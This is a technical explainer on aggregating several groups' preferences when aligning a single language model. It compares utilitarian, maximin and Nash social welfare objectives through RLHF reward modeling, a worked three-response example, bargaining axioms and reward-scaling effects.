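# Nash social welfare objectives for aligning one language model with several groups

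## Several groups, one model: the problem and three rules for solving it

Nash social welfare is a rule for making one choice on behalf of several people. It multiplies together everyone's gains from each option and selects the option with the largest product. The rule goes back to a 1950 paper on bargaining by the mathematician John Nash. Welfare economists usually compare it with two other rules, one that selects the option with the largest total gain and one that selects the option that leaves the worst-off person best off.

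Since 2022, researchers have applied the Nash rule to language models. Many people use the same model but want different things from it, such as more or less caution, a blunter or warmer tone, or a different treatment of a political question. Most of this conflict would go away if every group had its own model. When they share one, the training procedure sets a balance between the groups, whether or not anyone chose it.

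### Training on comparisons

A language model assigns probabilities to the text that might follow a piece of text. It can be described as a *policy* π, which gives a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible responses y for every prompt x. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the established way to shift that distribution toward responses people like. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and train a separate reward model to predict them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings. RLHF is now one of several stages that follow the initial training on text. Other stages teach the model to follow instructions or reward answers that a program can verify, while RLHF covers style and preferences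 that are hard to quantify. People are presumably most likely to differ on these matters.

The preferences usually arrive as comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such marks into scores. It supposes that each response has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring y to y′ depends on the gap between their rewards:

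P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A gap of 0 means a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 means 73 percent, and a gap of 4 means 98 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible under this formula. The formula uses only gaps, so the data cannot determine a zero point. Adding 5 to every reward on a prompt would leave every predicted choice the same.

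The last step changes the policy. The developer keeps a copy of the model from before preference training, the *reference policy* π_ref, and maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimizing a proxy too strongly leads to bad behaviour. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact optimum. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r(x, y)/β), where β is the penalty weight (the survey writes this weight as 1/β). If two responses were equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely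 as the other at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. So with a weak penalty, a small mistake in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour.

### What pooling does to disagreement

That pipeline fits a single reward function to everyone's pooled comparisons. The fitting procedure treats annotators as interchangeable, so if two people mark the same pair in opposite ways, the difference counts as noise around a shared opinion. When the disagreement is real, the fit amounts to a vote, and Halpern and colleagues identify the voting rule. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, the fitted reward ranks responses by their *Borda score*, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.

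At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's reward is zero, which makes the response's predicted win rate equal to its actual win rate. The predicted win rate rises strictly with the reward, so ranking the responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

Borda rankings tend to favour compromise, because a response that nearly everyone finds acceptable beats many alternatives, while polarizing responses rank low. But they only weakly reflect how strongly people feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that, for roughly bell-shaped utilities, a Borda count gives very strong likes and dislikes less weight than an average of utilities would. It also warns that the opposite error, catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous. On similar grounds, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*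 (2026) predicts from voting theory, but does not measure, that rare but important preferences will get smoothed away. Compromise options can also lose under Borda. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case, with different queries standing in for different people, in which the option with the highest total utility is not ranked first on any query and loses the Borda count by 3 points to 4.

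In the extreme case, pooling the groups' comparisons cancels out their preferences. In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) imagine a population in which half value one option at 1 and a second at 0, the other half have the reverse values, and everyone values a third option at 1 − ε, slightly less than their favourite. They argue that the pooled comparisons are then evenly split on every pair, so the learned reward is flat and the policy picks at random, for an average reward below 2/3. Always choosing the third option would give everyone 1 − ε, but the pooled comparisons don't show that it is better.

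The comparisons in this example tie exactly if annotators always mark the option they prefer, however slight the preference. They no longer tie if annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise, which the paper later assumes for each party. With ε = 0.1, people who favour the third option over an extreme have a fairly strong preference and those who favour the extreme have a weak one, so the third option wins about 59 percent of those comparisons and the pooled reward ranks it first. Pooling can therefore find a compromise when hesitation in the data reflects how much people care, but it misses the compromise when people answer decisively. Real annotators are probably somewhere in between.

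Either way, the data no longer record who wanted what. A population in which nobody has a preference and one divided into two halves with firm, opposite preferences both produce an even split on every pair, so no later step can treat them differently.

### Separate rewards and three ways to combine them

The obvious fix is to keep each group's comparisons separate. A *group* is any set of people with its own reward, even a single person. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons of group m gives a *group reward* r_m(x, y), a score for how much that group likes response y to prompt x. The *group value* V_m(π) is the average of r_m over prompts and the responses that the policy π gives.

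Each policy now has a list of values, one per group, and these lists alone do not determine which policy to choose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that estimating preferences by group raises the question of which aggregation rule to use, which anonymous, pooled RLHF sidesteps. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) notes that, in its own approach too, a developer who has a reward for every group must still arrive at one model.

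The *utilitarian* rule maximizes the sum of the group values, V_1(π) + … + V_M(π), or their average, which gives the same policy. The *maximin* rule, which some authors call egalitarian, maximizes the lowest group value. *MaxMin-RLHF* proposes this objective with the usual KL penalty subtracted.

The *Nash* rule needs one more ingredient, a *disagreement point*. This is a list of values d_m, one for each group, from which to count the group's gain g_m = V_m(π) − d_m. A common choice for d_m is whatever the group already gets from the reference policy. Among the policies that give every group a positive gain, the Nash rule maximizes the product

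g_1 × g_2 × … × g_M

or, equivalently, the sum of the logarithms of the gains. The restriction to positive gains is no formality, since two losses multiply to a positive number.

### One prompt, two groups, three responses

The three rules choose different policies in a small example with one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. Group 1 values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. Group 2 ranks them in the opposite order, valuing A at 0, B at 2 and C at 3. The policy may mix responses at random, there is no KL penalty, and the disagreement point is zero for both groups.

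| Rule | Policy | Group 1 value | Group 2 value | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | always A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Maximin | B with probability 3/7, C with 4/7 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 6.61 |
| Nash | always B | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |

The utilitarian rule adds up the groups' utilities for each response. A totals 10, B totals 8, and C totals 3. A mixture of responses cannot total more than the best response in it.

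Maximin takes more work. Among single responses B is best, because A and C each leave one group with nothing. Mixing improves on it. If the policy gives B with probability p and C otherwise, group 1 gets 6p and group 2 gets 3 − p. The lower of these is highest where they meet, at p = 3/7, with both groups at 18/7 or about 2.57. (Mixing A with C gets both groups only to 30/13, about 2.31.)

Under the Nash rule, B has a product of 6 × 2 = 12, and shifting any probability q > 0 from B to A or C lowers this product. Shifting it to A gives (6 + 4q)(2 − 2q) = 12 − 4q − 8q², and shifting it to C gives (6 − 6q)(2 + q) = 12 − 6q − 6q².

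Somebody can object to each of these outcomes. Under A, group 2 gets its worst response every time. The maximin mixture costs group 1 about 3.43 compared with B, in order to raise group 2 by 0.57. B is nobody's favourite, and a utilitarian who takes the numbers at face value will point out that it gives up 2 units of total reward. (Whether anyone should take the numbers at face value, when they come from two separately fitted reward models, is a fair question to put to that utilitarian.)

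Pooling the two groups in equal numbers gives a rather arbitrary answer on the same rewards. With decisive annotators, every pair ties and the pooled reward is the same for all three responses. With Bradley–Terry noise, the population prefers A to B 55 percent of the time, A to C 52 percent and B to C 63 percent. If the three responses are equally common among the candidates, B narrowly comes first, winning 54.1 percent of its comparisons with the other two, against 53.7 percent for A. But if C's share of the candidates falls from a third to 31 percent, A overtakes B. The winner therefore depends on how the candidates are sampled, even when neither group's preferences change. Halpern and colleagues also report that many developers reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote before fitting. With these numbers, A wins both of its majority votes and comes first outright.

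### From bargaining to language models

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. The disagreement point comes from this paper. It is the outcome in which the two people fail to cooperate, and Nash set both of their utilities to zero there. He allowed lotteries over agreements, just as the A/B/C example allows random mixing. From a few conditions on a fair bargain, he derived a single solution, the agreement with the largest product of utilities.

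In Nash's example, Bill and Jack trade belongings without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill had kept the ball, the total gain would have been 18 instead of 17, but Bill would have gained 14 and Jack 4, for a product of only 56. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also from 1950, derives a solution for cooperative games in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself.

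Bargaining theory concerns what self-interested parties would settle for. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, turned Nash's product of utility gains into a standard for what a whole society should prefer. Nash measured gains from the outcome when no deal is reached, while they measured gains from an "origin", one of the worst states for everybody. They proved that the Nash function is the only social welfare function that satisfies their criteria of rationality.

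Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) introduced the Nash product to language-model work in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on political questions, and a language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 statements that the group might all endorse. A reward model used each participant's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. A welfare function then combined the predictions to select a winner. This function chose among finished drafts and was not part of the loss used to train the language model. Bakker and colleagues assumed, "for simplicity", that scores are comparable between people. They used the utilitarian rule for their main results and put the maximin and Nash versions in an appendix, where they found no reliable difference between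 the rules.

Their welfare functions form a family with one parameter, α, which sets the aversion to inequality. The function is the average of the utilities at α = 0, their geometric mean at α = 1, and their minimum as α goes to infinity. The geometric mean has the same maximizer as the product, so α = 1 gives the Nash rule, which lies between the other two. Zhong and colleagues use essentially the same family but number it differently, with the Nash rule at α = 0 and the utilitarian rule at α = 1.

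Zhong and colleagues applied the Nash rule to the theory of learning from several parties' feedback. In the March 2024 version of their paper, which they have since revised and retitled, each party has its own Bradley–Terry reward. The learner looks for the policy with the largest product of the parties' gains, using an algorithm that allows for errors in the estimated rewards. They measure each party's gain from the lowest reward that any response would give it, and mention the reward under a reference policy as an alternative baseline. Their main results bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one when comparison data are limited.

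### Nash welfare is not Nash equilibrium

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) belongs to a separate line of work with a confusingly similar name. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another for the same prompt. Two policies then each produce a response, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response to the other's. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes this as a symmetric constant-sum game between two players. The aim is a policy that no rival beats more than half of the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, a different and better-known idea than Nash social welfare. The players are policies rather than groups, and the game involves neither a disagreement point nor a product of gains.

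The method can help where people disagree. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people, in almost equal numbers, whose combined preferences over three responses form a cycle. Optimizing a pooled reward selects only one response, and switches to another when the mix of types shifts slightly. The equilibrium gives each response a probability close to one third, and these probabilities change smoothly with the mix.

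In the A/B/C example, with groups of equal size, Bradley–Terry choices and no KL penalty, A beats B 55 percent of the time and C 52 percent of the time. A policy that always answers A therefore beats every other policy and is the only equilibrium. Nash learning from human feedback would give group 2 its worst response every time, while the Nash welfare rule, using the same rewards, gives both groups B.

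## The product of gains: what maximizing it implies

The full Nash objective is to maximize

Σ_m w_m · log(V_m(π) − d_m)

over the policies π that give every group a positive gain. With w_m = 1, every group counts once, however many people it contains. Setting w_m to the group's size makes every person count once instead, which has the same effect as raising each group's gain to the power of its size before multiplying. If group 1 in the A/B/C example has twice as many members as group 2 and the weights reflect this, the best policy answers A one time in six and B otherwise, and group 2's gain drops from 2 to 1.67.

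Equal weights also make the result depend on where the developer draws the boundaries between groups. If the developer splits one group into two with identical rewards, its gain enters the product twice. If groups are weighted by size, the split changes nothing, because the weights of the two parts add up to the original group's weight.

### Concave in the policy, not in the network

Each group's value is an average of rewards, so it is linear in the probabilities of the responses. For example, if a fair coin flip decides which of two policies answers, each group's value is halfway between its values under the two. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, and so is a sum of such logarithms with positive weights. The set of policies is convex, meaning that a mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. The set is still convex if the developer only allows policies within a fixed KL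 budget, because the KL divergence is convex.

So the objective has no suboptimal local maxima. It may have several optimal policies, but they all give the groups the same gains, because a mixture of two optima with different gains would score higher than either. Taking logarithms matters here because the raw product, although it has the same maximizers, isn't concave (with two groups, doubling both gains quadruples it).

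All of this requires a policy that can mix responses. Suppose response B didn't exist and the policy had to always choose A or always choose C. Either choice would leave one group with a gain of zero, so no policy would qualify. With mixing, the best policy gives A half the time and C half the time, for gains of 5 and 1.5. Zhong and colleagues design their Nash algorithm for deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. The gains available to such policies may not form a convex set, so the guarantees derived below don't automatically apply to them.

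They don't automatically apply to the output of a training run either. Training changes a network's parameters, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not produce the mixture of their policies. Concavity can fail even with a single parameter θ. If a network answers A with probability σ(θ) and B otherwise, group 1's gain is 6 + 4σ(θ), and the logarithm of this gain curves upward when θ is very negative. The results below therefore describe the best policy, which gradient training might not reach.

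### The exchange rate between groups

Let π* be the best policy, with gains g_1, …, g_M. Now hand a small fraction t of its responses over to some other allowed policy π. Group m's gain changes by t · (V_m(π) − V_m(π*)), and the logarithm of its gain changes by roughly that amount divided by g_m. Since π* is already the best policy, these changes can't add up to an improvement:

Σ_m w_m · (V_m(π) − V_m(π*)) / g_m ≤ 0 for every allowed π

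Rearranging this first-order condition shows that π* also maximizes the weighted sum Σ_m (w_m / g_m) · V_m(π). The Nash optimum is therefore a utilitarian optimum for rewards with *inverse-gain weights*, which are 1/g_m for each group if the groups count equally. Conversely, because the objective is concave, any policy that maximizes the weighted sum, with weights computed from its own gains, is a Nash optimum.

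At B the gains are 6 and 2, so the weights are 1/6 and 1/2, and a unit of reward for group 2 counts as much as three units for group 1. The weighted totals are

- A: 10/6 + 0/2 = 1.67
- B: 6/6 + 2/2 = 2
- C: 0/6 + 3/2 = 1.5

B comes out on top, and no mixture can do better than its best ingredient.

A developer can't replace the Nash objective with a weighted utilitarian sum at the outset, because choosing the weights 1/6 and 1/2 requires already knowing that the answer is B. In practice, a training method has to estimate the weights as it goes along. Even the correct weights may not single out the Nash solution. In the version without B, the even mixture of A and C has gains of 5 and 1.5, so the weights are 1/5 and 2/3. With these weights, A, C and every mixture of them score 2, so an optimizer could answer A every time and leave group 2 with no gain. Adding a KL penalty to the objective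 removes such ties, because the penalized sum has only one maximizer.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a trainer that uses similar weights, but there each objective's weight is approximately the reciprocal of how much the next update would improve that objective. A group that is already doing well could still get a large weight if the next update would barely help it.

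### Proportional fairness and a floor for every group

The fraction (V_m(π) − V_m(π*)) / g_m is the percentage change in group m's gain when switching from π* to π. So with equal weights, no switch away from the Nash optimum can make these percentages add up to more than zero, a property called *proportional fairness*. Switching from B to A would raise group 1's gain by 67 percent and eliminate group 2's, for a total of −33 percent. Switching to C would eliminate group 1's gain and raise group 2's by 50 percent, for a total of −50 percent. Switching to the maximin mixture would lower group 1's gain by 57 percent and raise group 2's by 29 percent, so the total is slightly better than A's but still negative.

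No group has a veto under this rule. With ten equally weighted groups, a policy that raised nine of the gains by 2 percent each would increase the product even if the tenth group lost 16 percent of its gain. The rule does exclude reducing any group's gain to zero, because the product would then be zero.

Proportional fairness also implies a minimum for each group. Adding M to both sides of the equal-weight condition turns it into a statement about ratios of gains:

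Σ_m g_m(π) / g_m ≤ M

Now choose π to suit group k as well as possible without putting any other group below its disagreement value, and write G_k for group k's gain under that policy. None of the ratios is negative, so group k's own ratio, G_k / g_k, can't exceed M. Hence

g_k ≥ G_k / M

Maximizing the product of gains gives each of M equally weighted groups at least 1/M of the most it could have gained without pushing any other group below the disagreement point. If groups are weighted by size, the fraction is the group's share of the population.

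In the A/B/C example, the floors are 10/2 = 5 for group 1 and 3/2 = 1.5 for group 2, and B exceeds both with gains of 6 and 2. Each of the other two rules leaves one group below its floor. The utilitarian choice gives group 2 no gain, and the maximin mixture gives group 1 only 2.57, about a quarter of its best possible gain.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of groups grows. With 100 equal groups, each is guaranteed only 1 percent of its largest possible gain. Even with two groups, the result can be very uneven. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, give an example that they think could count as unfair. Player 1 can receive at most 1, player 2 can receive at most 1 minus half of what player 1 receives, and the disagreement point is (0.2, 0.1). The Nash solution is (1, 0.5). Player 1 gains 0.8, the most it could gain.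 Player 2 could also have gained 0.8, but gains only 0.4, exactly the guaranteed minimum. If player 1 gave up a small amount, player 2 would receive only half of it. Player 1's gain would fall by the same percentage as player 2's rose, so the product would not increase.

Each group's guaranteed minimum gain is a fraction of G_k, and a KL limit changes what G_k is. Under a fixed KL budget, G_k is the best gain group k could get from any policy within the budget. If the objective uses a KL penalty instead, the policy that maximizes it is also the best policy under a budget equal to its own KL divergence. The same guarantee therefore holds, with G_k defined over policies at least as close to the reference policy as the chosen one.

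### Four axioms that force the product

Nash started from conditions on a fair bargain and derived the product from them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that such a result can either describe what rational negotiators would settle for, which is how Nash meant it, or serve as advice to an arbitrator. Groups of users don't negotiate over a training run, so a developer who uses the rule is in the arbitrator's position.

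In terms of groups and policies, the four axioms are:

- Pareto efficiency: no other allowed policy gives every group more.
- Symmetry: if swapping the groups would leave the set of possible gains unchanged, the groups receive equal gains.
- Invariance to scale and zero: multiplying one group's reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change the chosen policy, provided the group's disagreement value changes in the same way.
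- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen policy is still available, it remains the choice.

In his paper, Nash states only efficiency, symmetry and independence as conditions on the bargain. Invariance to the unit and zero point of each person's utility is already part of his definition of utility, which rests on the person's choices between gambles, because those choices don't determine the unit or the zero point.

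His proof is short enough to run on the A/B/C example. Start at B, where the gains are (6, 2). Invariance allows dividing group 1's rewards by 6 and group 2's by 2, which moves B to (1, 1), A to (1.67, 0) and C to (0, 1.5). On this scale, the two gains never add up to more than 2 under any policy. (That is the first-order condition again, since dividing by 6 and 2 amounts to applying the inverse-gain weights.)

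The rescaled problem is part of a larger, symmetric problem in which the groups could have any pair of nonnegative gains adding up to 2 or less. In the larger problem, symmetry requires equal gains and efficiency requires a total of 2, so the choice must be (1, 1). The rescaled problem also contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) must be the choice there too. Undoing the rescaling gives B.

The argument works for any number of groups, with M in place of 2. Without symmetry, the result is the weighted version of the rule, in which the weights are exponents on the gains. Kıbrıs describes these exponents as bargaining power. The start of this section used the same formula for a different reason, with the exponents set to group sizes.

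### The Kalai–Smorodinsky objection

Most of the controversy over Nash's axioms has been about independence. Efficiency and symmetry have attracted little opposition, and invariance raises separate questions for learned rewards. Kapeller and Steinerberger trace the criticism of independence to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) presented the best-known alternative, proving that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. They objected that adding new options in a group's favour can leave that group worse off under the Nash rule.

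Adding one response to the A/B/C example shows this. Suppose the model learns to give a response D, which group 1 values at 9 and group 2 at 1.6. Mixing D with the old responses raises the most group 2 can get at almost every level of gain for group 1. If group 1 gets 6, for instance, group 2 can now get 2.07, up from 2. Group 1's maximum is still 10. Yet the Nash rule switches from B, with a product of 12, to D, with a product of 14.4, and group 2's gain falls from 2 to 1.6.

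Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with *individual monotonicity*, which requires that adding options never make a group worse off if the other group's best possible gain stays the same. Their rule gives each group the same fraction of its best possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. Without D, the model answers B fifteen times out of sixteen and A otherwise, which gives both groups 62.5 percent of their best possible gains, or 6.25 and 1.875. With D available, the model mixes D and C, and both groups rise to about 66 percent, or 6.59 and 1.98.

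In Kapeller and Steinerberger's unfair-looking example, the same rule gives each player two thirds of its best possible gain.

For a language model, options expand whenever the model becomes more capable or the developer loosens the KL budget. A group could therefore lose, in principle, from an upgrade that made more of what it likes possible. Whether this is a defect depends on what one thinks of proportional fairness. D raises group 1's gain by 50 percent and lowers group 2's by 20 percent, so a developer who thinks percentages are the right way to weigh the groups should accept the trade. Group 2 also stays above its floor of 1.5.

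The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has an awkward property too, because removing a response it never gives can change its answers. Suppose a filter blocks C, which neither rule ever gives in the original example. Nash's rule still answers B, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts answering A two times out of seven. Group 2's gain under that rule drops from 1.875 to 1.43 because its best possible gain has fallen from 3 to 2. *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* presents a case of this kind as an objection to Nash. In that case, cutting off the top half of player 2's possible gains leaves the Nash solution unchanged, and player 2 can complain that the larger set of options should have entitled it to more.

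Kıbrıs works out which rules have which of these properties. For two groups, with maximin applied to gains, the pattern is:

| Rule | Unaffected by rescaling one group's reward | Unaffected by removing options it didn't choose | Never hurts a group when options grow in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | no | yes | no |
| Maximin | no | yes | yes |
| Nash | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | no | yes |

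No efficient and symmetric rule can have a "yes" in all three columns. By Nash's theorem, maximizing the product is the only such rule with a "yes" in the first two, and it has a "no" in the third.

### Why a training objective needs the contested axiom

Nash defended independence as a matter of consistency. If two people would agree that a bargain is fair when they have many options, they should also be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the options they won't use. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote the economist William Thomson's reply. If the lost options all favoured a particular person, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" That seems a fair question between two negotiators, because losing options can weaken a person's position even if nobody was going to choose them.

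A result in Nakada and Nakamura's own paper gives a stronger defence, at least for model training. It concerns efficient rules that respond continuously to the options, and a version of the axiom that allows for ties. Such a rule satisfies the axiom exactly when it always picks the top outcomes of one fixed, complete ranking of lists of gains. Anyone who trains a model by maximizing a fixed function of the group values has therefore already accepted the axiom. The utilitarian, maximin and Nash rules all satisfy it for this reason. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has no such function, because it measures each group's gain against that group's best possible gain. To use it, a developer would first have to find these best gains, presumably with a separate training run for each group, and find them again whenever the KL budget changed.

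Nakada and Nakamura then add scale invariance. Taking logarithms turns a rescaling of one group's gains into the addition of a constant. The ranking must stay the same when such constants are added, and they show that it must then follow a weighted sum of the logarithms. If the groups count equally, the weights are equal, which gives the Nash objective without assuming any negotiation. A developer who wants a fixed objective that doesn't depend on the units of each group's reward can therefore choose only the weights.

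The paper also questions the "complete ranking" part. Suppose an arbitrator can't say whether an equal outcome with low utilities is better than an unequal one with a high total, and then an improved version of the equal outcome becomes available. Dropping the old equal outcome and keeping the other two seems reasonable, but the axiom forbids it, because it requires keeping both or dropping both of any two options that were once tied for best. As an alternative, the paper proposes "coarse" rules that return several acceptable outcomes. One such rule rejects an outcome only if another beats it under each of several sets of Nash weights. That could help a developer who is unsure how to weight the groups, though someone would still have to pick one policy.

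*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which applies bargaining theory to agents who cannot communicate, states that the Nash solution can also be characterized by replacing independence with multilateral stability, an axiom introduced by Terje Lensberg. This axiom requires that if some groups' gains are fixed at their agreed levels and the other groups solve the remaining problem among themselves, those groups arrive at the same gains as before.

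Models of negotiation also lead to the Nash solution. In one that Kıbrıs describes, two players take turns proposing a division until one accepts, and the result approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient. This supports the rule as a prediction of what bargainers will agree to, but it is weaker support for applying the rule to people who never bargained and who might have had very unequal patience or power if they had.

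### The wider family

Requiring that the choice of policy not change when one group's reward is rescaled singles out the logarithm. Zhong and colleagues cite a theorem with six conditions, including a weaker one that multiplying everyone's utility by the same factor makes no difference. These conditions allow the whole one-parameter isoelastic family, which runs from the utilitarian rule through Nash to maximin. Its members differ in how quickly a group's weight falls as its gain grows. In Bakker and colleagues' numbering, a group with gain g has weight 1/g^α at the optimum, so the inverse-gain weights are the case α = 1. (In Zhong and colleagues' numbering, the exponent is 1 − α.) In the A/B/C example, B is the best policy for every exponent from about 0.63 to 1.63. Below that range the best policy starts to include A, and above it C.

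## Rescaling a group's reward: what the objective ignores and what it does not

Nash assumed that a person's utility has no natural unit or zero. The same holds for a group's reward in the training objective only under certain conditions, which a short proof establishes.

Replace group k's reward with

r′_k(x, y) = a · r_k(x, y) + b(x), where a > 0

The shift b(x) may differ between prompts, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it favours no policy over another. The group's value under any policy becomes V′_k(π) = a · V_k(π) + b̄, where b̄ is the average of b(x) over prompts. If the disagreement value is the group's value under some fixed policy, such as the reference policy, it becomes d′_k = a · d_k + b̄. Subtracting gives

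g′_k = a · g_k

With equal weights, multiplying group k's rewards by a multiplies every policy's product of gains by a and adds log a to its sum of log gains, so the same policy still ranks first. This also holds under a KL budget or with a KL penalty subtracted from the sum of logs. The inverse-gain weights offset the rescaling, since group k's weight 1/g_k is divided by a when its rewards are multiplied by a.

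Each group's reward can be multiplied by its own factor a, but that factor must be the same for every prompt. A factor that varied between prompts would change how much each prompt counts in the group's average, and might even change the group's favourite policy.

Some papers use "scale invariance" for a weaker property. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) gives scale invariance as a reason to use Nash welfare, but defines it as invariance to multiplying all utilities by the same constant. The sum and the minimum also have this property, so it is not a reason to prefer the product.

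### The A/B/C example in other units

Multiplying group 2's rewards by 10 makes them 0 for A, 20 for B and 30 for C. The total rewards across groups become 10, 26 and 30, so the utilitarian rule switches from A, group 2's worst response, to C, group 1's worst.

The maximin policy used to mix B and C. It now answers A 58 percent of the time and B 42 percent, which gives both groups an average reward of 8.33. Scaling up the rewards has hurt group 2, which now gets its worst response more than half the time.

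Under the Nash rule, the product at B rises from 12 to 120. Every other policy's product also rises tenfold, so B remains the choice.

The utilitarian rule picks A if the factor multiplying group 2's rewards is below 2, B if it is between 2 and 6, and C if it is above 6. Maximin picks B alone only at a factor of exactly 3. A developer who uses either rule therefore needs to know how to convert one group's reward units into the other's.

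### Where a learned reward gets its unit

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that comparisons don't determine the shift b(x). The model does fix the scale, since a given gap in reward always means the same chance of choosing the better response, but only by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Suppose a group's annotators choose according to a utility u plus random noise of size s. The chance of preferring y to y′ is then σ((u(y) − u(y′)) / s), and the fitted reward is u/s, so doubling the noise halves the reward. Comparisons determine only the ratio of utility to noise, so a group that cares a lot but labels carelessly can get the same fitted reward as one that cares little but labels carefully.

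If group 2's annotators in the example had been a third as noisy, the group's fitted rewards would have been three times as large. The utilitarian rule would then have picked B instead of A, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Disagreement within a group also shrinks its fitted rewards. Suppose three quarters of a group prefer one response by a reward gap of 4 and the other quarter prefer the alternative just as strongly. The group chooses the first response 74 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.05. If a group's annotators never contradict themselves or one another, the data place no upper limit on the scale, so the fitted rewards keep growing until regularization or the end of training stops them.

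The Nash rule corrects for a factor that multiplies all of a group's rewards, but some kinds of noise don't scale all rewards equally. If 10 percent of labels are flipped at random, a reward gap of 1 shrinks to 0.78 and a gap of 4 shrinks to 2.05. Strong preferences shrink proportionally more than weak ones, so rescaling the group's rewards can't restore the original gaps.

### How an objective loses the invariance

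Small changes to the formula can bring the units back. The consequences below follow from algebra and don't come from training experiments.

The first danger is the position of the KL penalty. If a developer subtracts it from the product itself, multiplying group k's reward by a turns the objective into

a · Π_m g_m − β · KL = a · (Π_m g_m − (β/a) · KL)

If the KL penalty is subtracted from the product of the groups' gains, multiplying one group's rewards by ten has the same effect as making the penalty ten times weaker, so the policy can move further from the reference policy on every group's behalf. Using the geometric mean of the M groups' gains instead only reduces this effect, since scaling one group's rewards by a then weakens the penalty by a factor of a^(1/M). If the penalty is subtracted from the sum of logs, the meaning of β doesn't depend on any group's unit. Doubling one group's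 gain adds 0.69 to the sum, which offsets 0.69/β of KL divergence.

A developer might instead put the penalty inside each group's utility, so that group m's gain becomes g_m − β · KL. Rescaling then gives

a · g_k − β · KL = a · (g_k − (β/a) · KL)

so a group with small rewards faces a heavier penalty than the others. Suppose the reference policy in the A/B/C example gives each response a third of the time and serves as the disagreement point. Always answering B raises group 1 by 0.67 and group 2 by 0.33, at a KL divergence of 1.10. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.11 and both groups still gain. Divide group 2's rewards by 10, though, and its gain of 0.033 no longer covers the penalty. The Nash rule must then reject B, because one group's net gain is negative. A group with noisy labels could hold the whole model close to the reference policy in this way.

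Adding a fixed constant to the gains is another common change. *TriAlign* (2026), which trains language models with an objective inspired by Nash welfare, multiplies R_i + ε over social groups, where R_i is a group's return and ε is a small constant for numerical stability. For any such constant c,

log(a · g + c) = log a + log(g + c/a)

so shrinking a group's rewards has the same effect as enlarging the constant for that group alone. With c = 1, the best policy in the A/B/C example is still B. If group 2's rewards are then halved, the policy answers A one time in eight, and if they are divided by 10 it always answers A. A constant of 0.01 is much safer, since group 2's rewards would have to shrink about a hundredfold before B stopped being best.

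The constant can be large. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, the revised version of the paper with the Nash algorithm, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) add a constant C_0 to every party's reward. To guarantee that all values are positive, C_0 must exceed the largest reward the rest of the formula can produce. It cancels out of every Bradley–Terry comparison, but they acknowledge that different choices of C_0 may lead to different best policies. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) say that Nash welfare depends on how rewards are scaled and shifted. That is true of a product of raw values, where a shift can change the best policy, but not of a product of gains over a baseline computed from the same reward.

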